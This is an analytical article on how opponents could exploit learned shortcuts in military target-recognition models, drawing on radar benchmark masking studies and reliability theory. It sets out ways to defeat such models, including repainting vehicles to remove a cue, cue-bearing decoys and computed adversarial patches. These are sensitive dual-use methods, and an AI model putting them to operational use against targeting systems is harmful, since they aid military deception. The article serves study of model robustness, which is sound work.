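# How opponents can exploit a targeting model's learned shortcuts with decoys and camouflage

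## Learned shortcuts, target recognition and the two aims of deception

A target recogniser is a model that detects or classifies military objects in sensor data such as drone video, heat images or radar. Armed forces want such models because their sensors collect more imagery than analysts can search. This was the reason for Project Maven, the American effort to apply computer vision to drone video, according to a May 2022 article in *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute. People have long deceived observers by painting or covering their real equipment and by setting out false equipment. Both methods can also be tried against a model, but the model may not rely on the same features as a human lookout. It may rely on something that happened to appear with the targets in its training images, such as the ground they stood on or the paint they usually wear. An opponent who identifies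 that feature can remove it from real targets or add it to false ones, and the model's owners may not notice the weakness because the model still scores well on tests.

### How developers train and score a target recogniser

A targeting model learns what a tank looks like from labelled images, not from a written description. Developers collect images, label each one ("tank", "truck", "nothing"), and use an algorithm to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. A model could achieve this by memorising the images, so developers hold some back and test the finished model on those. The held-out images usually come from the same collection as the rest.

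MSTAR, the main public benchmark for radar, is a good example. It contains images of ten types of military vehicle from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes gathered along a flight path into an image of the ground. Under the standard procedure, a network trains on images from a radar looking down at 17 degrees and is then tested on identifying the vehicles in images from 15 degrees. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, followed this procedure with 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images, and the network got 99.1% right. That figure measures only how well the network does on more images of the same sort. On a newer collection of civilian vehicles, Shaya's network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the scenes it had trained on, but 22.8% on new scenes.

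A network can do so well on the one and so badly on the other partly because of what training rewards. A cue is any feature of the input that moves the model's output. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out the mathematics for two classes. The label y is +1 for a target and −1 for anything else, and f(x) is the value of some feature of the image x, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. The model adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight, and training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible. With the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, raising the weight on f lowers the loss at a rate that equals E[y · f(x)], the average product of label and feature, and depends on nothing else about f.

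Suppose f takes only the values +1 and −1, and agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, equally often for both classes. Then the average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A feature that agrees in 90% of the images gets 0.80. Training favours the first feature, even if it measures the mud under the vehicle and the second measures the gun. The losses in everyday use are more complicated, but they don't depend on what a feature measures either.

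### What a shortcut is

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change, where the rule the designers intended would still work. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the star is at the top right or bottom left, and the moon is at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify all these images correctly: one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and one on position. The network learned the position rule. Testing it on held-out images with the same arrangement did not reveal this, because all three rules give the same answers on those images. When the experimenters changed the positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

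In target recognition, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training and test data but is not part of what makes the object a target. A shortcut is undiscovered if the model's developers and users do not know that the model relies on it. Deciding which cues are part of what makes something a target takes human judgement. A tank's hot engine is a borderline case, but mud on the tank is clearly a shortcut cue if it predicts the label.

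Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report a well-known civilian case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the scans were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health, so a scan's source was a good predictor of its label. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.931 on held-out scans from the two systems and 0.815 on scans from a third, in Indiana. Ranking the scans by hospital system alone gave 0.861 on the two-system test.

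The drop in Indiana could have other causes, and the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues got more convincing evidence from an experiment in which they set the pneumonia rates themselves. When the rate was 5% at both hospital systems, the network scored 0.739 on held-out scans and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the National Institutes of Health, it scored 0.899 on held-out scans and 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the shortcut therefore raised the score on held-out scans and lowered it in Indiana.

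Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital a scan came from, and it was in this network that the metal token technicians place on the patient stood out. Even this network did not need the token, since most regions of a scan were enough to identify the hospital. Retellings often say instead that the pneumonia network read the token, and Geirhos and colleagues tell it more or less that way. There is good evidence, then, that the hospital served as a shortcut, but much less about which marks in the image revealed the hospital. Newer models still rely on shortcuts. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, edited a single disease into scans that showed none, and found that current models, some of them large foundation models, then raised their estimates for other diseases too.

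The *Proceedings* article gives a similar naval example. Suppose a model learns from photographs in which destroyers and aircraft carriers have grey hulls, while container ships have black, blue or green ones. Hull colour predicts the label almost perfectly, so the model learns to rely on it, and testing on held-out photographs of the same fleets will not reveal this reliance. If a navy then repaints a destroyer in a container ship's colours, the model will classify it as a container ship.

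This is a thought experiment, which the *Proceedings* article does not test. It requires the model not just to use colour but to give it more weight than everything else it has learned about ships, because the repainted destroyer still has a destroyer's outline and guns. There is some reason to doubt that a model always would. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), a study of other kinds of images, including skin-cancer images, reports that models learn sound features alongside spurious ones, and use the spurious ones when a test image has them. A ship recogniser of that kind might well take a grey freighter for a warship and still recognise the blue destroyer.

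### Misses, false alarms and the two aims

A miss, or false negative, is a real target that the model fails to report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a non-target that the model reports as a target. Most models output a score, and their users choose the threshold above which a score counts as a detection. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but can greatly increase false alarms. When Zech and colleagues set their thresholds to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, their two-hospital network also flagged about 77% of the Indiana scans without pneumonia.

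Someone trying to deceive a target recogniser wants to cause either a miss or a false alarm. Camouflage is meant to cause a miss by changing a real target's appearance so that the observer doesn't recognise it, which leaves the target free to move and shoot. A decoy is a false object meant to pass for a target and so cause a false alarm, like the inflatable tanks that the Allies set out before the Normandy landings. A false alarm may waste a missile or some hours of an analyst's time. If there are enough false alarms, the operators may stop trusting the model, and real targets then escape as well.

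Some disguises make the model report the wrong kind of object. Whether this error is a miss or a false alarm depends on what the user is looking for. For example, a destroyer misidentified as a container ship is a miss for a user looking for warships but a false alarm for one counting container ships.

A shortcut can in principle serve both aims. If a model has learned to associate grey with warships, an opponent may be able to hide a destroyer by painting it blue, or pass a freighter off as a warship by painting it grey. False alarms of this sort also occur without deliberate deception. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) examined a network that sorted street scenes by whether they contained a car. It classified about 97% of the held-out scenes correctly, yet image patches showing rubbish bins or a kerb counted strongly towards "car".

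### Shortcuts, computed patterns and unfamiliar appearances

A model may fail to find a disguised vehicle because the disguise exploited a learned shortcut, because it used a computed pattern, or merely because the vehicle looked unfamiliar. The failure alone does not show which of these was the cause, and discussions of the subject often treat them as the same.

A shortcut in the sense above is a cue that a person can see and name, such as hull colour, grass or the hospital. An opponent who knows the cue needs to know very little else about the model, and can add or remove the cue with paint.

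An opponent can also compute a deceptive pattern without knowing which features the model relies on. For each pixel of an image, a program works out whether a lighter or darker value would increase the model's error, shifts every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeats. A person may see the result as noise or notice no change. Such a pattern, when printed or painted, is called an adversarial patch. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of disguised uncrewed boats, includes square patches for the lower hull, and the same procedure can either hide the boat or change its class, depending on the objective. The calculation requires a model, so an opponent who cannot get the real one must use a surrogate, which is a model trained as a stand-in. The boat study used two detectors as surrogates and a third as the real target.

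Researchers dispute what these patterns exploit. Ilyas and colleagues argue that they exploit real regularities in the data which people cannot perceive. In one experiment they altered ordinary photographs very slightly until a network gave each one a wrong label, and then trained a new network on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". The new network nevertheless did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the alterations must have carried something that really is associated with cats. On this account, a computed pattern exploits something much like a shortcut, except that nobody can name it.

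Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, locate the weakness in the model instead. A network that represents more features than it has internal dimensions must let them overlap, so activating one partly activates others. An attacker can therefore craft an input that activates features in combinations natural data never produce. Such an input need not match any single cue in the training images. The two accounts are compatible because Ilyas and colleagues leave room for other causes, and Stevinson and colleagues claim that overlap is a sufficient cause, not a necessary one. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, favour the overlap explanation but write that the field has no consensus. As Rosenzweig and colleagues concede, there is also no sharp line between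 adversarial patterns and shortcuts that people can name.

Failing to recognise an object because it looks unfamiliar is different from being misled by a learned shortcut. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways new data can differ from training data. Let z be a feature that is not part of what makes the object what it is, with distribution p in training and q afterwards. In a correlation shift, z occurs in both but goes with different labels y, so p(y | z) ≠ q(y | z). In a diversity shift, z occurs in only one of them, so p(z) or q(z) is zero. The blue destroyer is a correlation shift, since the training data included plenty of blue hulls, all on merchant ships. A destroyer under a heap of fishing nets is a diversity shift. If the model misses that destroyer, the miss is not evidence that it relies on hull colour or any other shortcut, because the training data contained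 nothing similar and a human lookout might have been puzzled too.

It therefore matters whether each experiment or field report in the following sections concerns a nameable shortcut, a computed pattern or an unfamiliar appearance. Any of the three could explain why a detector misses a vehicle after it is repainted, and the striped trucks of the war in Ukraine present this difficulty. Experimenters can separate these explanations better than field observers can. They can make an equally strange change that leaves the suspected cue in place and see whether the model still finds the target, or they can put the cue on something that is not a target. An unfamiliar appearance alone is unlikely to make a model report a warship, so a false alarm on a grey-painted freighter would be much better evidence of a colour shortcut than a miss on a destroyer under nets.

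## Theory: why a measured error rate does not limit what an opponent can cause

A navy might consider using a ship recogniser that missed, say, 2.4% of the warships in a test on held-out images. This miss rate is an average over those warships. If the model relies on grey paint, the average combines a low miss rate for grey warships with a much higher one for warships of other colours. An enemy can then choose which rate applies to its warships by choosing what colour to paint them.

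### Removing the cue from real targets

Let q be the share of targets that carry the cue. Let e1 be the miss rate for targets with the cue, and e0 the miss rate for targets without it. The overall miss rate is then

R(q) = q·e1 + (1 − q)·e0

The people who assemble the test images fix q, usually without knowing it. In the field, the opponent chooses q.

Suppose 98% of the warships in a test set are grey, and the model misses 1% of the grey ones and 70% of the others. Out of 1,000 warships, it misses about 10 of the 980 grey ones and 14 of the other 20, so the developers report a miss rate of 2.4%. If the enemy then repaints its whole fleet in other colours, the share of grey warships, q, falls to zero and the miss rate rises to 70%, although the model has not changed.

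A second model might also miss 24 of the 1,000 warships, but miss grey ships and other ships at the same rate. Repainting the fleet would leave its miss rate at 2.4%. The two models have the same headline score, so telling them apart would require sorting the misses by hull colour, which would show that 14 of the first model's 24 misses come from just 20 ships. But nobody would know to sort by hull colour while the shortcut is undiscovered.

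A measured error rate can still put a useful upper limit on e0. Since q·e1 is never negative, e0 cannot be more than R/(1 − q). In the example this limit is 119%, which rules out nothing because no error rate can exceed 100%. If half the warships in the test had been other colours, the same 2.4% would have meant that e0 was at most 4.8%. So a low error rate is reassuring about any cue that many of the test targets lack, even one nobody has thought of, but not about cues that nearly all of them share.

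Researchers have measured gaps of this kind on real images, though not of military targets. They divide the data into groups by label and cue, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) does, and report accuracy on the worst group as well as the average. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that ordinary training gave 57.3% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), some models had error rates close to 0 where the shortcut held and close to 1 where it didn't. The experimenters had tuned these models for accuracy on held-out data with the same correlation, which suggests that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on such data can favour the shortcut. Such failures hardly affect average accuracy while exceptions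 to the correlation are rare, as *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) points out, but they lower it substantially once exceptions make up more of the data.

Repainting does not make the second model in the example less accurate, but other attacks might. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves that if points are spread evenly over a sphere in a space of many dimensions, a model that gets even a small fixed fraction of them wrong must have errors close to most of the others, however the errors are arranged. If real images were spread this way, an opponent who can compute a pattern might find an error near almost any image, without using a cue that anyone could name. Real images are not spread this way, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the result probably does not explain practical adversarial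 examples by itself.

### Adding the cue to decoys

Decoys lower the share of the model's reports that are correct. In a second invented example, a drone surveys an area that contains 10 real targets and 1,000 ordinary objects, such as lorries and sheds. On average, the model reports 9.9 of the targets and 1.8 of the ordinary objects, so 85% of its 11.7 reports are correct. The opponent then sets out 50 decoys that carry the cue, and the model reports each one as a target 80% of the time. That adds an average of 40 false alarms, so only 9.9 of 51.7 reports are correct, or about 19%.

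The model still finds 99% of the real targets and still gives false alarms on only 0.18% of the ordinary objects. If the opponent had brought in 50 more lorries instead of the decoys, the expected number of false alarms would have risen by 0.09. The decoys cause so many more false alarms because the opponent chose them from the small class of objects that the model gets wrong.

Eleven such decoys are enough to make most of the reports false, and 500 reduce the share of correct reports to 2.4%. The opponent can keep making the reports less reliable for as long as it can pay for more decoys, whereas using camouflage to remove the cue cannot raise the miss rate above e0.

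However, the 85% depends on how many real targets are in the area. If there had been one instead of ten, only about 35% of the reports would have been correct, even without deception. A decoy can also succeed 80% of the time without exploiting a shortcut. A good inflatable tank might fool a model that relies on the right features, and it might fool a human analyst too. The shortcut makes decoys cheaper because they only have to reproduce the cue. For example, if the model relies on churned mud, the opponent may only need a tractor to churn up the ground.

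### What a run of successes proves

Developers can put a tighter limit on a model's miss rate by testing it on more targets. Suppose a model faces 3,000 targets and misses none. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% when p is 0.001. The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper limit as 3/n when none of n patients has the effect, and warns against concluding that the treatment never causes it.

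But the p in this calculation is R(q) at the test's own value of q. If every test target carries the cue and the model never misses a target with the cue, it will pass all 3,000 trials, even if it would miss every target without the cue. If instead one target in 10,000 lacks the cue and the model misses 70% of those, it still has an 81% chance of passing all 3,000.

Engineers who assess safety software estimate the probability that a system will fail on a demand drawn at random from its operational profile, which is the mix of demands it faces, as in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). When the profile changes, they have to recompute the estimate. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) recomputes it by estimating the failure rate for each kind of demand as 1/(2 + t), where t is the number of tests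 of that kind without a failure, and weighting each estimate by that kind's share of the profile.

A model might complete 3,000 trials without a miss, 2,940 of them with grey ships and 60 with ships of other colours. This method gives an estimated miss rate of 0.07% for the test's own mix of colours. If the enemy repaints every ship another colour, the estimate rises to 1/62, or 1.6%, about 25 times higher. That is still a respectable figure, because the 60 successes are evidence about ships of other colours. But only a developer who already suspects that colour matters would divide the trials by colour.

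The 0.1% figure may be too optimistic even for the test distribution, because the calculation treats the trials as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic". Three thousand pictures of a few vehicles in one field on one afternoon provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials.

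An opponent doesn't pick cases at random. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested simulated humanoid robots that had learned to stand without falling. When starting poses were chosen at random, a typical robot fell about once in 110,000 attempts. The researchers then trained a second model to predict which starting poses were risky, using records of the robot's failures earlier in its training. With this model, they typically found a fall within 33 attempts. Random testing could also have produced any of the poses they chose. However, they needed the training records, which an opponent would not normally have.

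### Repeated looks and many weapons with one model

A drone that circles a field gets several looks at each vehicle, and this ought to reduce misses. If each look had a separate 2.4% chance of missing the target, the chance of missing it three times in a row would be about 1 in 74,000. Reliance on a cue makes this figure far too low. For the first ship recogniser, with its rates of 1% and 70%, the chance of three misses in a row is

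0.98 × 0.01³ + 0.02 × 0.70³ ≈ 0.7%

This rate is about 500 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the few ships that lack the cue. Once the enemy repaints the fleet, the rate rises to 0.70³, or 34%.

Even this calculation optimistically assumes that, among repainted ships, a miss on one look doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. If the model misses a particular destroyer because it is blue, the destroyer will still be blue on the next pass, and in the extreme case the miss rate stays at 70% no matter how many looks the model gets. A real system's miss rate would probably be between 34% and 70%, because a new angle or better light sometimes helps.

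Weapons that share a model have the same problem. Suppose twenty drones carry the first ship recogniser and each is looking for a different warship. On the test distribution, they will miss an average of about 0.5 ships in total. After the repainting, they will miss about 14, all on the same day. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the think tank CNAS, argues that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon, so armed forces should consider the damage that all of them could do at once. A commentary in Small Wars Journal makes a similar point using a 2003 incident in which an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. That failure was in a single battery's identification system, whereas a flaw in a shared model would be present wherever the model runs.

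Using several different models helps only if they fail on different targets. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson) tested software engineers' hope that independently written programs would fail independently and so could outvote each other's mistakes. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a later analysis of the experiment, describes 27 programs that programmers at two universities wrote separately from the same specification. Each program was extremely reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict.

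These were ordinary programs, not trained models. Models trained on the same images have a more direct reason to fail together, because using the same cue lowered the loss for all of them. Shared failure isn't inevitable, though. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that systems with shared components tend to fail the same people, but also evidence that equally accurate models often disagree about individual cases.

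*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020) recommends redundancy between different kinds of input. A sticker may cause a car's camera system to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but the car can still stop if its laser or radar detects crossing traffic. Radar would likewise be a good check on a model that relies on hull colour, but a worse one on a model that relies on churned ground, which may be visible in the radar image too.

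Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual objections to sharing one algorithm either fail or are not decisive. Their examples are hiring, lending, medicine and criminal justice, where the main fear is that one algorithm will turn the same people away everywhere. They may well be right about those fields, but it's hard to see how their conclusion would carry over to war, where an enemy is looking for the error that all the weapons share.

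### Who knows about the shortcut

The harm a shortcut does also depends on who knows about it. The table uses the first ship recogniser and assumes developers tell users what they know.

| Who knows | Miss rate that users expect | Miss rate that they get |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 2.4% | 2.4%, while conditions resemble the test |
| Developer only | 1% for grey ships, 70% for others | The same, or lower after a repair |
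| Opponent only | 2.4% | Up to 70% |
| Both sides | Up to 70% | Up to 70%, or lower after a repair |

The opponent gains most when only it knows about the shortcut, partly because users then draw the wrong conclusion when the model reports nothing. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 50% chance that a warship is in a certain bay, and the model doesn't report one. If we ignore false alarms and the miss rate is 2.4%, the commander should lower that estimate to about 2%. But if the true miss rate is 70%, the estimate should fall only to about 41%, and a commander who knew this would send someone to look.

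If neither side knows about the cue, nobody is deliberately changing q, but it can still change because a new region or season may happen to remove the cue from most targets. Shaya's network for civilian vehicles lost most of its accuracy on new scenes with no enemy involved. Such accidents are no more likely at the worst moment than at any other, whereas an opponent can time a repainting for the day of an attack.

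If only the developer knows about the shortcut, it is an ordinary engineering problem. The developer can measure e0, warn users about ships of other colours, and perhaps retrain the model.

When both sides know, much depends on who has to move first. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker goes first, because they can collect examples of the deception and train a new model on them. On this view, repainting a fleet might work once and then show the other side what to look for. Lohn is less hopeful, judging that retraining a model generally costs more than finding a new attack.

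### The worst error an opponent can afford to cause

The ship example allows only one change, and real opponents have many. Let x be a target as it would ordinarily appear, and let A(x) be the set of all versions of it that the opponent can afford to produce, including the unaltered one. Let ℓ be 1 if the model gets a version wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The quantity that matters against an informed opponent is

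W = E[ max ℓ(x′) over all x′ in A(x) ]

This is the worst result that the opponent can arrange for each target, averaged over targets. The ordinary error rate is the special case in which A(x) contains only x. The formula adapts one from *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018), where the allowed versions are all realistic inputs within a small distance of x. That suits a study of computed patterns, but distance is a poor measure of how hard a change is for an opponent to make. An opponent may easily repaint a ship, which alters thousands of pixels, but may be unable to control the exact shade of each pixel in a photograph that its enemy takes.

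The enemy's budget can greatly affect the ship recogniser's miss rate. If the enemy has enough paint for every ship, the miss rate rises to 70%. If it has enough for only half of the grey ships, q falls to 0.49 and the miss rate is 36%.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that nuclear regulators require several layers of protection and repeated checks on the assumptions behind the safety case, rather than judging a plant's safety by its expected outcome. The worst case is hard even to measure for a learned model. Testers can only try the changes they think of, so the error they find is a lower limit on W, the worst-case error. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues showed how misleading such tests can be by attacking several published defences with stronger search methods. The accuracy of one defence fell from 75% in the original tests to below 10%, and that of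 another fell from 75% to zero.

### Objections

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research on defending models against deception uses rules that no real attacker would follow. Typically, the attacker gets a randomly chosen image and may alter it only very slightly. Gilmer and colleagues say well over fifty papers use these rules, but they could not find a real system where an attack required an unnoticeable change. Someone who wants a self-driving car to run a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, without knowing anything about machine learning.

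The complaint about tiny changes does little to weaken the present argument. A navy can repaint a destroyer in a noticeable colour as long as the ship still works. Gilmer and colleagues themselves regard this type of attack as realistic, and give the example of malicious software, which attackers can rewrite however they like as long as it still runs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. An army, however, has a clear military reason to mislead enemy weapons.

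A tarpaulin or a barn hides a tank from a human analyst and from a model with no shortcuts. If covering the tank is as easy as removing the cue and works as well, the shortcut adds no danger, and the whole rise from 2.4% to 70% shouldn't be attributed to it. The shortcut matters when ordinary concealment is difficult, for instance because the tank has to drive and shoot. I expect this is common in war, but the theory doesn't establish it.

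Gilmer and colleagues also say that we should assume a model with more test errors is less secure. This is sensible when nothing else is known about two models, but it doesn't help us choose between the two ship recognisers, which have the same number of errors. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with the emphasis on how many errors a model makes. In his view, security also depends on whether the errors are easy to find and repeat, and whether many models share them. Errors caused by a shortcut are likely to be easy to find, easy to repeat and shared by many models.

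The argument also applies to people. Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage and disguises deceive them. An analyst who finds tanks by looking for their tracks has an e1 and an e0, just as a model does. But armies have long experience of what deceives people, and a model's failures may not follow the same pattern.

Another objection is that opponents can't control some cues. An army can't change the season, and it may not be able to move its tanks off the only road. If an opponent has no practical way to remove a cue, q doesn't change and the measured miss rate still holds. Gilmer and colleagues make a related point about malicious software, where an imperfect detector can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard to alter. For such a cue, the objection fully answers the argument, but perhaps only for misses. Tanks can hardly avoid leaving tracks in snow, but anyone with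 a suitable tractor can make tracks where there are no tanks. So even when an opponent can't remove a cue, it may still be very useful for decoys.

The last objection is that the opponent may never learn what the cue is. This weakens the argument a good deal, because the jump to 70% assumes that the opponent knows what to change. It may still happen by luck, if an army that has never heard of the model repaints its vehicles for the winter. In general, though, the chance of discovery has to enter the calculation. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) takes the view that operators should multiply the probability of damage by its expected size. If k is the probability that the opponent has found the cue and removed it from every ship, the expected miss rate is

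(1 − k) × 2.4% + k × 70%

With k at 10%, this comes to about 9%. That figure averages two very different outcomes. The model performs as claimed nine times out of ten and misses most of the fleet the tenth time.

The same formula shows when it is worth giving up some test accuracy to remove a shortcut. Suppose a rival model misses 5% of warships whatever their colour. Its error rate on the test is twice as high, but it is the better choice if k is more than about 4%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation of this kind for a real image classifier, in which one defence was worth the lost accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. With thresholds this low, a shortcut can matter even if an opponent is unlikely to find the cue. But the formula doesn't give k, which depends on how easily an opponent can work out a cue without having the model.

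## Controlled tests of what target recognisers rely on

The ship recogniser in the last section was hypothetical. To test whether real target recognisers rely on cues such as hull colour, an experimenter has to change one part of the image, keep the rest the same and measure how accuracy changes. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with radar images of vehicles, where they usually suspect that the recogniser relies on the ground around the vehicle.

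### How a masking test works

The radar benchmarks consist of small square images, called chips, each containing one vehicle. In a masking test, the experimenter blanks out part of every chip, trains a network on what is left, and scores it on test chips with the same part blanked out. Shaya trained networks on four kinds of input: the whole chip; the background alone, with a square of pixels around the vehicle set to zero; the vehicle alone, with everything outside such a square set to zero; and a map of where the blank square lay, with no radar image.

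The map tests whether the square's position reveals the type of vehicle. The square had the same size for every vehicle in a test, so its size could not reveal that a bus is longer than a car. But in one of the two datasets the vehicles are off-centre, and if the buses happened to stand further to the left than the cars, a network could use the square's position to tell them apart. A network that gets only the map has no other information to use, so its score shows how much the position reveals.

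Each type of input has its own network, so a high score on the background alone proves only that the surroundings contain enough information to identify the vehicle. A network trained on whole chips could learn from the vehicle instead. To find out whether it uses the background, someone has to train a network on whole chips and then alter the background.

### MSTAR with the vehicles removed

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies of radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR, a dataset from the 1990s. The ten vehicles in MSTAR, including tanks, armoured carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer, stood on flat grass.

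Shaya's 99.1% on whole MSTAR chips came from ConvNeXt-Small, an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs. All of Shaya's results are averages of three training runs. Blanking out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128-pixel chip left only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide, but the network still named the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A small network with no pretraining scored 80.6% on whole chips, 61.8% on the 16-pixel frame and 39.9% on a frame only 8 pixels wide.

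Radar shadows sticking out from under the mask probably don't explain this. A vehicle's shadow is the dark strip behind it that the beam cannot reach, and its shape depends on the vehicle. By Shaya's account, Heiligers and Huizing got 77.0% accuracy in 2018 from shadows alone. But if shadows were responsible here, a bigger mask should have lowered the score sharply. Enlarging the square from 64 to 96 pixels lowered it only from 74.9% to 73.3%.

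In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) partly explained how networks could identify a vehicle from the grass around it. (ATR stands for automatic target recognition.) The signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground around it, differed from one vehicle type to another, and each type had much the same ratio in the training and test images. The height, density and wetness of the grass all affect how brightly it shows up on radar. When Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter so that every vehicle was between about 3.5 and 5 times as bright as its surroundings, the networks relied on the clutter less. The larger networks still relied on it a good deal, probably because rescaling leaves the texture of the grass unchanged.

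Shaya recounts that in 2004 and 2005, before the field used deep networks, Schumacher and colleagues had already shown that several recognition methods did well on MSTAR because the training and test chips shared the same clutter, and had warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions. In *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, a survey of work on MSTAR, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) list the shared background as one of the dataset's major flaws. They add that researchers who try to avoid it crop the chips to different sizes, so some background may remain and the results are hard to compare.

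More recently, Milligan (2026) argued in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, an AAAI symposium paper, that centred vehicles, uniform backgrounds and fixed-size chips make the benchmark too easy. Milligan trained a network that scored 93% on MSTAR, and considers the dataset good for building and debugging a classifier but poor for judging whether it would work in the field. The advice is sound, but Milligan ran no masking test, so the paper does not establish which regularities the network used.

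Milligan also reports that accuracy fell to 41% on ATRNet-STAR, but this figure is best disregarded. The results cover ten military vehicles, whereas the published ATRNet-STAR contains only civilian ones. Milligan describes the network as the same in both tests, but its MSTAR results cover seven classes, which exclude several of the ten vehicles.

### Whether networks trained on whole chips use the grass

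Several works mention the earlier findings. One of them, the 2022 conference paper *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, describes past networks as classifying MSTAR targets "solely based on clutter". That is certainly true of networks given only clutter, but a network given the whole chip could also use the vehicle, which alone was enough for 98.5% accuracy in Shaya's test.

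Belloni, Aouf and Balleri (2020), in *Explainability of deep SAR ATR through feature analysis*, studied an already trained network. According to Shaya's summary, blanking out the clutter cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%, while blanking out the target cut it to 27%. These results could mean that the network relied on the grass almost as much as on the vehicle. However, the network had never been shown a vehicle surrounded by blank pixels, so some of the drop from blanking out the clutter may have come from the image's unfamiliar appearance rather than the loss of a cue.

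Replacing the real ground around a vehicle with other real ground is a fairer test, because the chip still looks like a radar image. It is also the closest test to what happens when an army moves a vehicle to a different field. Shaya reports that when Geng and colleagues did this, accuracy fell by about 40 points, to between 50% and 60%, which is a large drop given that the vehicle itself had not changed.

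Li and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit for a correct answer among the parts of the chip. The method comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it shares out a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the clutter C, the target T and the shadow H. The payoff v is the network's score for the correct class when some of these regions are intact and random noise replaces the others. Suppose the experimenter starts with nothing but noise and restores the regions one by one, in each of the six possible orders. The Shapley value of the clutter is the average amount by which restoring it raises the score:

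φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,H) − v(H)] + ⅓[v(C,T,H) − v(T,H)]

Averaging over the orders matters because a region may add little once another has supplied the same information. Across eight networks, the clutter's share of the total ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of them it was larger than the target's. Choosing by test accuracy would have selected the network with the 50% share, a smaller relative of the one Shaya used, which scored highest at 98.2%. The network with the 27% share scored 97.2%.

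Noise-filled regions also differ from the images a network was trained on, so the exact shares depend on what the experimenter uses to replace a removed region. Still, Belloni's blanking, Geng's exchange and Li's Shapley values, which have different weaknesses, all indicate that networks trained on whole MSTAR chips make substantial use of the clutter.

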